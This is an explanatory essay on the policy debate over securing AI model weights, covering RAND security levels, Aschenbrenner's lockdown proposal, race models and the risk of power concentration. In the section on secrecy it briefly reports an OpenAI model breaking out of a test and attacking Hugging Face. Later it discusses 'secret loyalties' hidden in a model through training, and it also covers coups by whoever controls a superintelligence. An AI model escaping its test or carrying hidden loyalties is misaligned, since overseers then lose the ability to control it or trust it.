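# The critics' case that AI weight security feeds a US–China race and concentrates power

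## What weight security means and the case the critics answer

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights by running the model over huge quantities of text and other data on a cluster of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. This takes a great deal of money, expertise and computing power, but copying the finished file takes very little of each. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without its developer's restrictions.

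Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders or insiders from copying a model's weights without permission. Some researchers, officials and investors want American companies to guard weights as a national defence secret, above all against China. Critics of this position argue that treating AI models as defence secrets, or justifying their protection as a contest with China, could push the two countries into a race and leave the most advanced systems with a few companies and the state.

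### Weights, distillation and algorithmic secrets

A rival can profit from an American lab's work without obtaining the weights. One way is distillation, in which the rival puts many questions to a model through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that a company can hardly block distillation without making its product less useful, but that the effect is sometimes overstated. He had not seen anyone demonstrate conclusively that the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

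American legislators have since taken a more serious view. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". If that is right, a lab could keep its weights perfectly safe and still lose much of its lead to competitors who extract capabilities through ordinary access to its models.

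The other route is the leak of algorithmic secrets, the methods a lab uses to train its models and make them efficient. These are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, rather than kept in a single file that could be guarded. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND counts 44 ways of attacking these secrets.

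### RAND's five levels and where the labs stand

Most of the debate about protecting weights uses a scale from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They worked through 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive was a co-author, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The scale has five security levels:

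- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional attackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the standard operations of the world's most capable state hacking agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop those same agencies when the target is their top priority.

Nobody has a ready-made recipe for the last of these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at one, appeared only in 2026.

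The labs' security plans are easier to find out about than their current security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 outside analysis by Attack Surface AI, put the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to state attackers. Outside comparisons found that the companies' published plans did not promise much more. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety commitments, found that Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 and reserved SL4 for systems that have more or less replaced humans in AI research. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), only Anthropic said it aimed to protect against states, and it did not seem on track to do so by the time it expected AI to speed up AI progress dramatically. OpenAI planned to write a higher standard later, and xAI had published nothing about future security.

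Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, gave a commercial explanation for this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He argued that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that do not, and that some of the harm from weak security does not reduce the company's profits. If a foreign adversary plants a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. This is an argument for some form of government involvement, and it does not depend on any view about China's intentions.

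### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for locking models down is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. He published it in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. The chapter concerns AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

He first argues that if a rival can steal the file containing a model's weights, American spending and talent give the US no advantage, because the theft lets the rival catch up at once. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models set off what he calls an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI. Even if China were far behind, it could steal that model and start its own intelligence explosion, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

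He then argues that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe and get through the volatile period around it, while a lead of one to two months would leave no margin. Even a few months' advantage in superintelligence might be militarily decisive, so China would be tempted to skip precautions, and the United States would have to take enormous risks to avoid Chinese dominance. On this account, good security prevents a desperate race, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics expect.

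He then argues that companies cannot provide such security alone, because states regularly hack Microsoft and only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal AGI weights after a private crash security programme, if the theft were China's top priority. The expert estimated that reducing the probability to single digits would require "more or less, a government project".

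To counter that threat, he wants the data centres that train and run models to be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and as well protected physically as the most secure military bases. Researchers would hold security clearances, submit to constant monitoring and integrity tests, have less freedom to leave, and work in the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use for classified material. Running any code would need sign-off from several people, and the NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in. To those who worry that this would slow research, he replies that America does better to keep 90 per cent of its research speed as a national advantage than to go at full speed and have everything stolen.

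Aschenbrenner conceded that weight security did not matter much in 2024, since stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the methods used to train it. He still considered security urgent because secure clusters take years to develop and because he thought the labs were already leaking algorithmic secrets. He expected key breakthroughs to reach China within 12 to 24 months.

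That period ended in mid-2026, and some parts of the argument have held up better than others. The models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so his reason for discounting their theft has weakened. But he also expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, and security can only preserve a lead that exists. The House Homeland Security Committee now says Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, offer near-frontier performance. The inference from "companies need government help" to "more or less, a government project" is also weaker than the rest of the argument, since it relies on one anonymous estimate.

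### How real is the threat?

In the clearest American case, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files to a personal account while building ties with Chinese technology companies. The Justice Department charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files contained highly valuable trade secrets about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, but no model weights.

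Other incidents support the central claim but don't prove it. Attack Surface AI reports that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a third-party contractor's access. Gaining access to use a model is different from stealing its weights, but a company's failure to prevent unauthorised use reduces confidence that it can prevent theft.

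Some stronger claims have less public evidence behind them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report calling for tighter state involvement, asserts that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said that China was getting nightly downloads of American AI research and code, and called this his own assumption. The House Select Committee on China emphasized smuggled chips and distillation in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Witnesses at a House hearing that June described decades of Chinese technology theft, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures, as Magnier reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026).

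None of these cases shows China copying the weights of a leading American model. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a careful intelligence service would leave no public trace. But without a known case, the argument for weight security rests more on states' abilities and motives than on known thefts.

### Can the labs do it at a bearable cost?

In his essay, Brundage supports securing weights while accepting most of the difficulties. He largely agrees that defending algorithmic secrets against states is hopeless, or would slow research so much as to defeat its purpose, but he disagrees about weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, which he considers a conservative figure, fills a few terabytes. Nobody can memorise it or pass it on in conversation, and almost no one needs a copy, since even researchers at the labs can do nearly all their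 work by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs.

Engineers can therefore keep the weights in something like a vault with narrow, supervised openings. Brundage imagines hardware and software at both ends of every cable that let through only certain kinds of data in limited volumes, a rule that several people must sign off before any weights leave, and guards around the building. He compares this to protecting the private keys that secure internet communication. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, but their holders routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them. Governments could share the cost by funding research into chips that keep data encrypted during use, which did not yet work at the scale of production models.

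Brundage's proposal is much narrower than Aschenbrenner's. He rejects security clearances for everyone at the frontier companies, because too many of the people they depend on are not American citizens, and he warns that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. He would reserve the strictest protection for a few systems, and he values the open release of some others. Nobody has yet shown that such a vault works for a frontier model in daily commercial use, and Brundage says only that he has seen no argument that it is impossible. If he is right, a critic can oppose clearances, secrecy and state control of research without opposing weight security.

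### The commission's Manhattan Project

The proposal that drew the most criticism came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*, issued in November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress establish and fund a programme, modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

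The commission attached two measures. Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategy, and quoted commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that China was racing towards AGI. Critics soon disputed the evidence for that claim.

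Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, defended it by arguing that being first is what counts. He told a hearing on the report that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first (The Washington Times, 2024). In an interview with Axios in February 2025, he described the programme as a set of contracts with industry, modelled on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, and said that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked whether humans might lose control of such systems, he acknowledged risks that the country would have to confront, and said that he would rather see the capability in American hands than Chinese ones. His answer was mostly about who should have AGI, although the question was whether anyone could control it.

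In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that American leadership in AGI is vital but that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a template. They prefer the Apollo program, which they see as an effort of the whole society.

No public programme of the kind has followed. The closest White House initiative was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It aims to apply AI to scientific research through the Department of Energy's laboratories, and it leaves companies to build frontier models. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes Congress as unprepared and far from consensus with the president on what government's role in AI should be.

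The commission no longer gives an AGI project priority, at least in public. The first of the ten key items in its *Recommendations* for 2025 is a new agency for export controls and sanctions. None of the ten openly calls for an AGI project, although the second, on technology competition with China, is classified. When the host of the ChinaTalk podcast asked whether that item was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex and added that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. The host replied that a few trillion dollars of private capital had done the job without the government.

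By March 2026 the commission's staff were writing about other things. *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on China's open models and the industrial data their use generates. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". According to a Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's main AI proposals are independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a new condition on exports of advanced chips. The summary does not mention an AGI project.

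### Three policies under one name

People who argue about "locking down" AI often conflate three policies that a government or company can adopt separately. Protection against theft keeps people from copying weights without permission. A company can protect its weights this way and still sell use of the model to anyone, as the companies behind the popular chatbots do. Access restriction limits who may use a model or download its weights. Anthropic restricted access when it gave Mythos Preview only a limited release in 2026, and any developer that doesn't publish its weights restricts access in a milder form. A Manhattan-style project changes who builds the technology by moving development into a single, state-backed and largely secret programme.

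The three overlap in places. Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless if they are published, so a lab that wants that protection must restrict access at least by not publishing them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also cites RAND's finding that defending against the most capable states may be impossible without government assistance. But that assistance can be threat intelligence, help with vetting or money for secure chips, none of which puts the state in charge of research. Aschenbrenner goes further, from government help to something like a government project, which he defends in another chapter, *The Project*. The USCC, by contrast, began by recommending a national programme to reach AGI first, and neither of the two measures it spelled out would have protected any model's weights.

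## How secure weights and talk of national security could speed up a race

Critics give three reasons to doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that good security prevents a desperate race. Secure weights make winning more valuable. Rivals who cannot spy on a project have a motive to attack it. And a government that treats AI as a matter of national survival may find it hard to slow down even when it is ahead.

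### The value of winning

The online post *Hot Take* argues that each improvement in security makes investing in AI and racing to build it more attractive, because fewer actors can steal the result. It compares two extremes, with the real world somewhere between them. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to get there first.

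To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country values sole possession of AGI at 100, shared possession at 50 and a rival's sole possession at 0. If the loser has a 90 per cent chance of soon copying the winner's system, winning is worth 55 (a tenth of 100 plus nine tenths of 50) and losing is worth 45 (nine tenths of 50).

| Chance that the loser soon copies the winner | Value of winning | Value of losing | Difference |
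|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |

The difference determines how much a country should be willing to spend on winning. For example, a crash programme might cost 10 and raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Its expected gain would be 2 if theft is easy and 18 if theft is hard, so it would be worth the money only if theft is hard.

Better security in just one country raises the stakes for both. Suppose American labs cut China's chance of copying them to 10 per cent, while America's chance of copying a Chinese lab stays at 90 per cent. The difference between winning and losing rises from 10 to 50 for each country. The United States would gain more by winning because it would probably keep what it built to itself, and China would lose more by losing because it could no longer count on getting a copy.

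Some opponents of racing already base part of their case on weak security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than advocates of a race suppose, partly because rivals can steal weights or carry out lesser thefts that still erase much of the leader's lead. The expected benefit of racing is therefore lower. The paper acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent such attacks reliably, perhaps with help from AI, which would remove this reason for restraint.

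The incentive argument fits companies poorly, though. *Hot Take* points out that if states can already steal models from the leading labs, nobody should be investing much in AGI, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. A likely explanation is that investors expect to make money by selling access to models, and that a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy would take few of those customers. The argument applies better to governments, which care more about their power relative to other governments.

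### Why a close race could be worse

A successful theft also narrows the leader's lead, which gives both sides more reason to hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, in which a sprint to copy and scale up a model called Agent-2 begins after a foreign power obtains its weights. In the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. It often surprised players late in the game, when they discovered that failing to secure their systems might have wasted all their earlier efforts. The scenario and the games reflect what their designers and players expect, so they are weak evidence of what states would do.

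*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model that lets us compare the two effects. In the model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, where 1 means no risk of disaster. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit and so reduces the chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster harms both states equally. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a state loses when its rival wins and deploys the technology successfully.

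The result is simplest when both states know each other's capabilities and the smallest advantage in performance decides the race. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1:

safety = lead ÷ enmity

In the formula, secure weights raise enmity, because a loser that cannot copy the winner's weights loses more. This is the critics' argument. The reply is that secure weights also protect the lead. The leader becomes more careful only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

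In the earlier illustration, with winning scaled to 1 as in the model, enmity is 0.18 when the loser has a 90 per cent chance of copying the winner and 0.95 when it has a 10 per cent chance. By this rough estimate, security would have to make the lead about five times as large to keep the leader as careful as before. Aschenbrenner's figures imply a much larger increase, since he compares a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. If theft would only cut a six-month lead to three months, the critics would be right.

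This calculation applies the model beyond its scope, since the model does not include theft and takes each side's capability as given. It also uses the extreme case. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, a state gains less by cutting corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides generally take more care.

In another model, a closer race is not always more dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when competitors are highly hostile and the weaker one is fairly close behind, it will gamble on an unsafe technology to get ahead. The shared risk falls if it catches up, so a theft that brings a hostile rival almost level could be worse than one that brings it fully level. But in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that know they are level are the most tempted to cut corners.

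### How much a thief would gain

China's best open-weight models can help estimate the size of the lead that weight security protects. They show roughly what Chinese developers can achieve without stealing American weights, although those developers may have distilled American models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model is behind by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

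Other measures give a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scores about as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models did half a year earlier. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

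A thief who took the weights of a leading American model would thus gain three to ten months, and perhaps more if the model was unreleased. That is much less than the lead of years that Aschenbrenner hoped American labs would have. It also weakens the incentive argument. If the loser in the earlier illustration had a 60 per cent chance of soon catching up through its own work, even perfect weight security would leave a difference of 40 between winning and losing, compared with 100 if the loser had no other way to catch up.

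A few months would matter far more during the kind of intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects. There would then be a strong case for protecting a model, but also a strong incentive to race, because secure possession would be so valuable. Anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion has to take both effects seriously, though both matter less if progress is gradual.

*Hot Take* concedes that concern about misuse strengthens the case for security. A criminal group with stolen weights could do harm without changing who is ahead in the race, and the incentive argument does not account for that harm.

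### If spying fails, a rival may attack

The incentive argument assumes that the loser of a race accepts the result. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what a rival would do if it expected to lose. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that advocates of a race make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, one so large that not even a nuclear-armed rival could resist. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

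They argue that these assumptions create a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If espionage works, China can steal the project's research and weights and keep pace at little cost, so the project fails to secure a lead. If espionage fails, the project could leave America able to disable China's nuclear deterrent, which gives China a reason to stop the project by force before it is finished.

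Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy the American lead while keeping the conflict limited. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang later proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. If protecting the weights means gathering people and computers at a few sites, strict security could also make an attack easier, because a single strike can do more damage.

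Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions, any of which would let the United States build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. The first is that China has not realised what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have lost its own reason to race. The second is that the United States hides its progress. They consider this unlikely, because a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. The third is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough to make an attack unnecessary. That would require a very close race, with nearly all resources going into speed, which would leave none of the time for safety that a lead was supposed to provide.

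The reasoning holds only if both sides expect AI to give a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, Katzke and Futerman say, AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military capability and defeat existing deterrents, including nuclear ones. If AI instead spread gradually through armies and economies, as electricity did, rivals could keep up through their own work. Stealing a model would still be useful to them, but failing to steal it would not threaten their survival, so they would have little reason to risk a war over it.

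Even under these assumptions, a stronger reason to attack might not be enough. An attacker would have to believe it could find and destroy the right facilities, and that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge the danger of retaliation but argue a desperate state might accept it. They support this partly with the games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

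The dilemma also treats espionage as all or nothing, although spies can often learn how far a rival has got without being able to copy its work. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States could not reliably learn even that. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

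Better information can also intensify a race. In the same paper's model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically cut safety when they learn they are close. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. So a lab that kept its weights secure but let outsiders verify roughly what its models could do might avoid a false alarm like the one in the 1950s, though it could also reveal that a rival was close.

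### The language of national survival

The third criticism concerns what happens when advocates justify security, or a state-backed project, as a matter of national survival. A lab can protect its weights without this justification or any mention of China, as it would protect any other valuable property. Gideon Futerman made this criticism in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Deogin five months before *The Manhattan Trap*.

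Futerman draws on securitisation theory, from international relations. It holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. Measures outside normal politics then become acceptable. The size of the harm does not by itself determine whether this happens. Futerman imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a realistic option.

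People who want to protect the nation tend to turn to military strength and deterrence, whereas restraint and shared limits make more sense if the aim is to protect humanity as a whole. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner's essay series strongly favours protecting the nation and presents China, rather than superintelligence itself, as the main threat. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the series and 6 of "humanity".

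Futerman's historical evidence comes from a 2023 dissertation by the political scientist Nathan Sears on why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. Sears found that efforts failed when the great powers could not agree that humanity's survival came first and instead prioritized their own. In the 1940s, for example, some atomic scientists wanted international control of nuclear technology. The United States proposed a version of this in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Futerman counts the responses to the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes for framing threats in terms of humanity's survival.

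These cases show a pattern, but they don't establish that the framing caused the failures. Sears treats rivalry between great powers as central, and he lists the distribution of power among the conditions that make a national framing more likely. Intense rivalry could produce both the framing and the failure to cooperate. The successes were not all complete either, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and went on developing them in secret.

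Futerman makes a more specific argument against Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. He argues that the government would have to persuade itself and the public that national survival depends on being first, then set that belief aside when victory seems near. He doubts that a security establishment would do this, because such institutions readily believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead. By 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had more than 1,000.

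These precedents give reason to doubt that a lead will produce restraint. The comparison is inexact, because extra missiles did not threaten to escape American control, and a government that feared losing control of a superintelligence would have a selfish reason to slow down. But it would have to recognise the danger first, and secrecy could make that harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so weaken public debate about the risks. Fear of a rival's decisive advantage could then lead even responsible developers to cut corners.

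### Clare's reply and Futerman's concession

Stephen Clare replied on the forum that Futerman had compared two narratives and neglected incentives. Clare pointed out that Aschenbrenner does discuss a treaty, but rejects it because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. That is a claim about how states would behave, so Futerman could not refute it by showing that Aschenbrenner's way of talking was dangerous.

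Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage, but he did not accept its conclusion. He answered that whether a treaty would hold depends on what states want. If they mainly want to survive, they may prefer a stable agreement to a race that threatens everyone. (*The Manhattan Trap* later developed this idea as a "trust dilemma".) He added that predicting an unavoidable race can help cause one, and that national security might not be the best way to frame the problem even if a pause proved impossible.

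Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation. But he wanted a comparison of the dangers on both sides, because an attempt at cooperation could also fail and carry its own risks, including proliferation and lasting authoritarian rule. Futerman's essay does not provide that comparison.

The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because incentives depend partly on beliefs. In the worked example, a rival's sole possession of AGI was worth 0, but a government's estimate of that value depends on what its advisers and the public say about the rival. Language that exaggerates the threat can therefore strengthen the incentive to race. Language matters less where the danger is real and both sides can see it. In that case, changing it would do little unless each side had some way to check what the other was doing.

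Justifying emergency measures by humanity's survival instead of the nation's would not remove every problem with them, because someone would still have to decide what that survival requires. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to an earlier article by Sears, warn that such measures could also erode normal politics and serve the interests of powerful states.

In his essay, Futerman accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights may be useful, but says that governments could easily pursue them through "normal politics", without treating AI as a matter of national survival. By this standard, Brundage's vault for weights would be acceptable but a secret national project would not.

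Two weeks later, in the comments, he was less sure about cybersecurity. If rivals can steal advanced models, he wrote, then building them is more dangerous and brings less advantage, which might make a pause more likely. He even thought America might do some good by sharing weights with China. This is the incentive argument again, and it depends on governments noticing how insecure the models are and slowing down because of it. If they build the models anyway, poor security adds to the danger without slowing development.

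## How locking down models could concentrate power in a few labs and the state

The critics' other main objection is that securing model weights could concentrate power within a country. They fear that costly security rules would favour rich companies with good government connections, that secrecy would stop outsiders from checking what those companies and officials build, and that merging the labs into a national project would end the remaining competition.

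### Cost and clearance

Securing model weights against states is expensive, and some of the cost is about the same for a small company as for a large one. In a hypothetical example, guards, vetting and secure storage cost $500 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $1 billion. A law requiring such security could push the smaller company out of the market.

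Figures for the cost of strict security are hard to find. Katzke and Futerman write that air gaps and intense surveillance "may incur substantial costs" and put off talented researchers, but they give no estimate. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, but he doesn't say what it would cost to stop them. Without an estimate, nobody can tell how many companies a strict standard would exclude. It may exclude few, since a company that can't afford the security may not be able to afford to train a frontier model either. The cost would matter more if the rules also covered weaker models, which Arnold would leave unregulated.

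Public money for security could widen the gap between companies. Arnold wants the government to treat security as a joint investment and expects federal partnerships to strengthen the leading labs financially. This would make security affordable for them, but it would also subsidise companies that are already ahead.

Companies would also need the government's trust. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel argues that giving the US government early access to models can help a lab win contracts and keep competitors out. A lab can also lose the government's favour for reasons unrelated to how well it guards its models. Hurel recounts that after Anthropic clashed with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic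 sued.

Even the favoured companies could lose some independence. Hurel points out that without shared standards each lab has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a risk is in a poor position to refuse them.

### Secrecy and control at home

If a superintelligence could defeat any foreign military, the people who controlled it could probably also overpower their opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman use this point against the claim that America must win the race to protect liberal democracy. A single company, project leader or part of the national security establishment would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a successful coup far more likely.

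Katzke and Futerman compare a superintelligence to soldiers, who should refuse illegal orders. It would likewise have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles would take political and legal effort as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time or openness for it. They doubt that democratic institutions could restrain so much power even if such principles were in place.

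Secrecy hides abuses from the people who might stop them, but it does not create the military advantage, since a decisive system built in public would make its controllers just as strong. The argument also assumes that this advantage would be decisive. If several companies have models of similar strength, none can easily dominate the others.

Secrecy may also be hard to reverse once officials classify information about AI. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they know enough to oversee the technology. Outsiders without clearances could not test that claim. For now, outsiders still have a role. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on evaluating what had gone wrong after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

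Protecting model weights requires much less secrecy than the clearances and sealed rooms Aschenbrenner proposes. A lab can secure its weights and still publish test results, admit outside evaluators and protect whistleblowers. His measures go further because he also wants to protect algorithmic secrets, which means controlling what researchers say.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compare a single project with several competing ones. They are most confident that merging these projects would concentrate power. A merger would remove rivals with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the merged project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be left with weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving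 fewer independent centres of power.

Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project could more easily give its models "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve a particular person or group, because fewer independent experts could detect them. A government could try to limit the project's power, for example by letting it do only the initial training and safety testing and making it share models close to the frontier with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But officials could drop that requirement, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

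The effect of centralising on racing is less clear. Western labs would no longer compete with each other to be first, but they would lose a reason to compete on safety. Pooling their chips could lengthen America's lead over China, giving America more time to pause. But China might centralise as well, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. Hadshar and Davidson share Futerman's worry that talk of beating China would make a pause harder.

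A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging projects is more likely to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and motive for a major effort to steal them.

One objection is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If a thief has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of five equally advanced labs, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project would be safer unless it attracted so much extra effort that the thief's chance against it rose above 41 per cent. The objection is weaker if the least secure lab is also well behind the others, since its model is worth less. The government could also set a minimum security standard for every lab, and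 Hadshar and Davidson expect it to be willing and able to do so.

Overall, they think the effects are very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They name several ways they could be wrong. One is that they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that one project would reduce it, could reasonably accept more concentrated power.

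They also reject the view that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, at least two developers could make a profit.

### The restrictions of 2026

These arguments got a practical test in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its Mythos Preview model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

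The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on 2 June, sets out the government's role. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

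On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards redirect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of those safeguards, for vetted partners.

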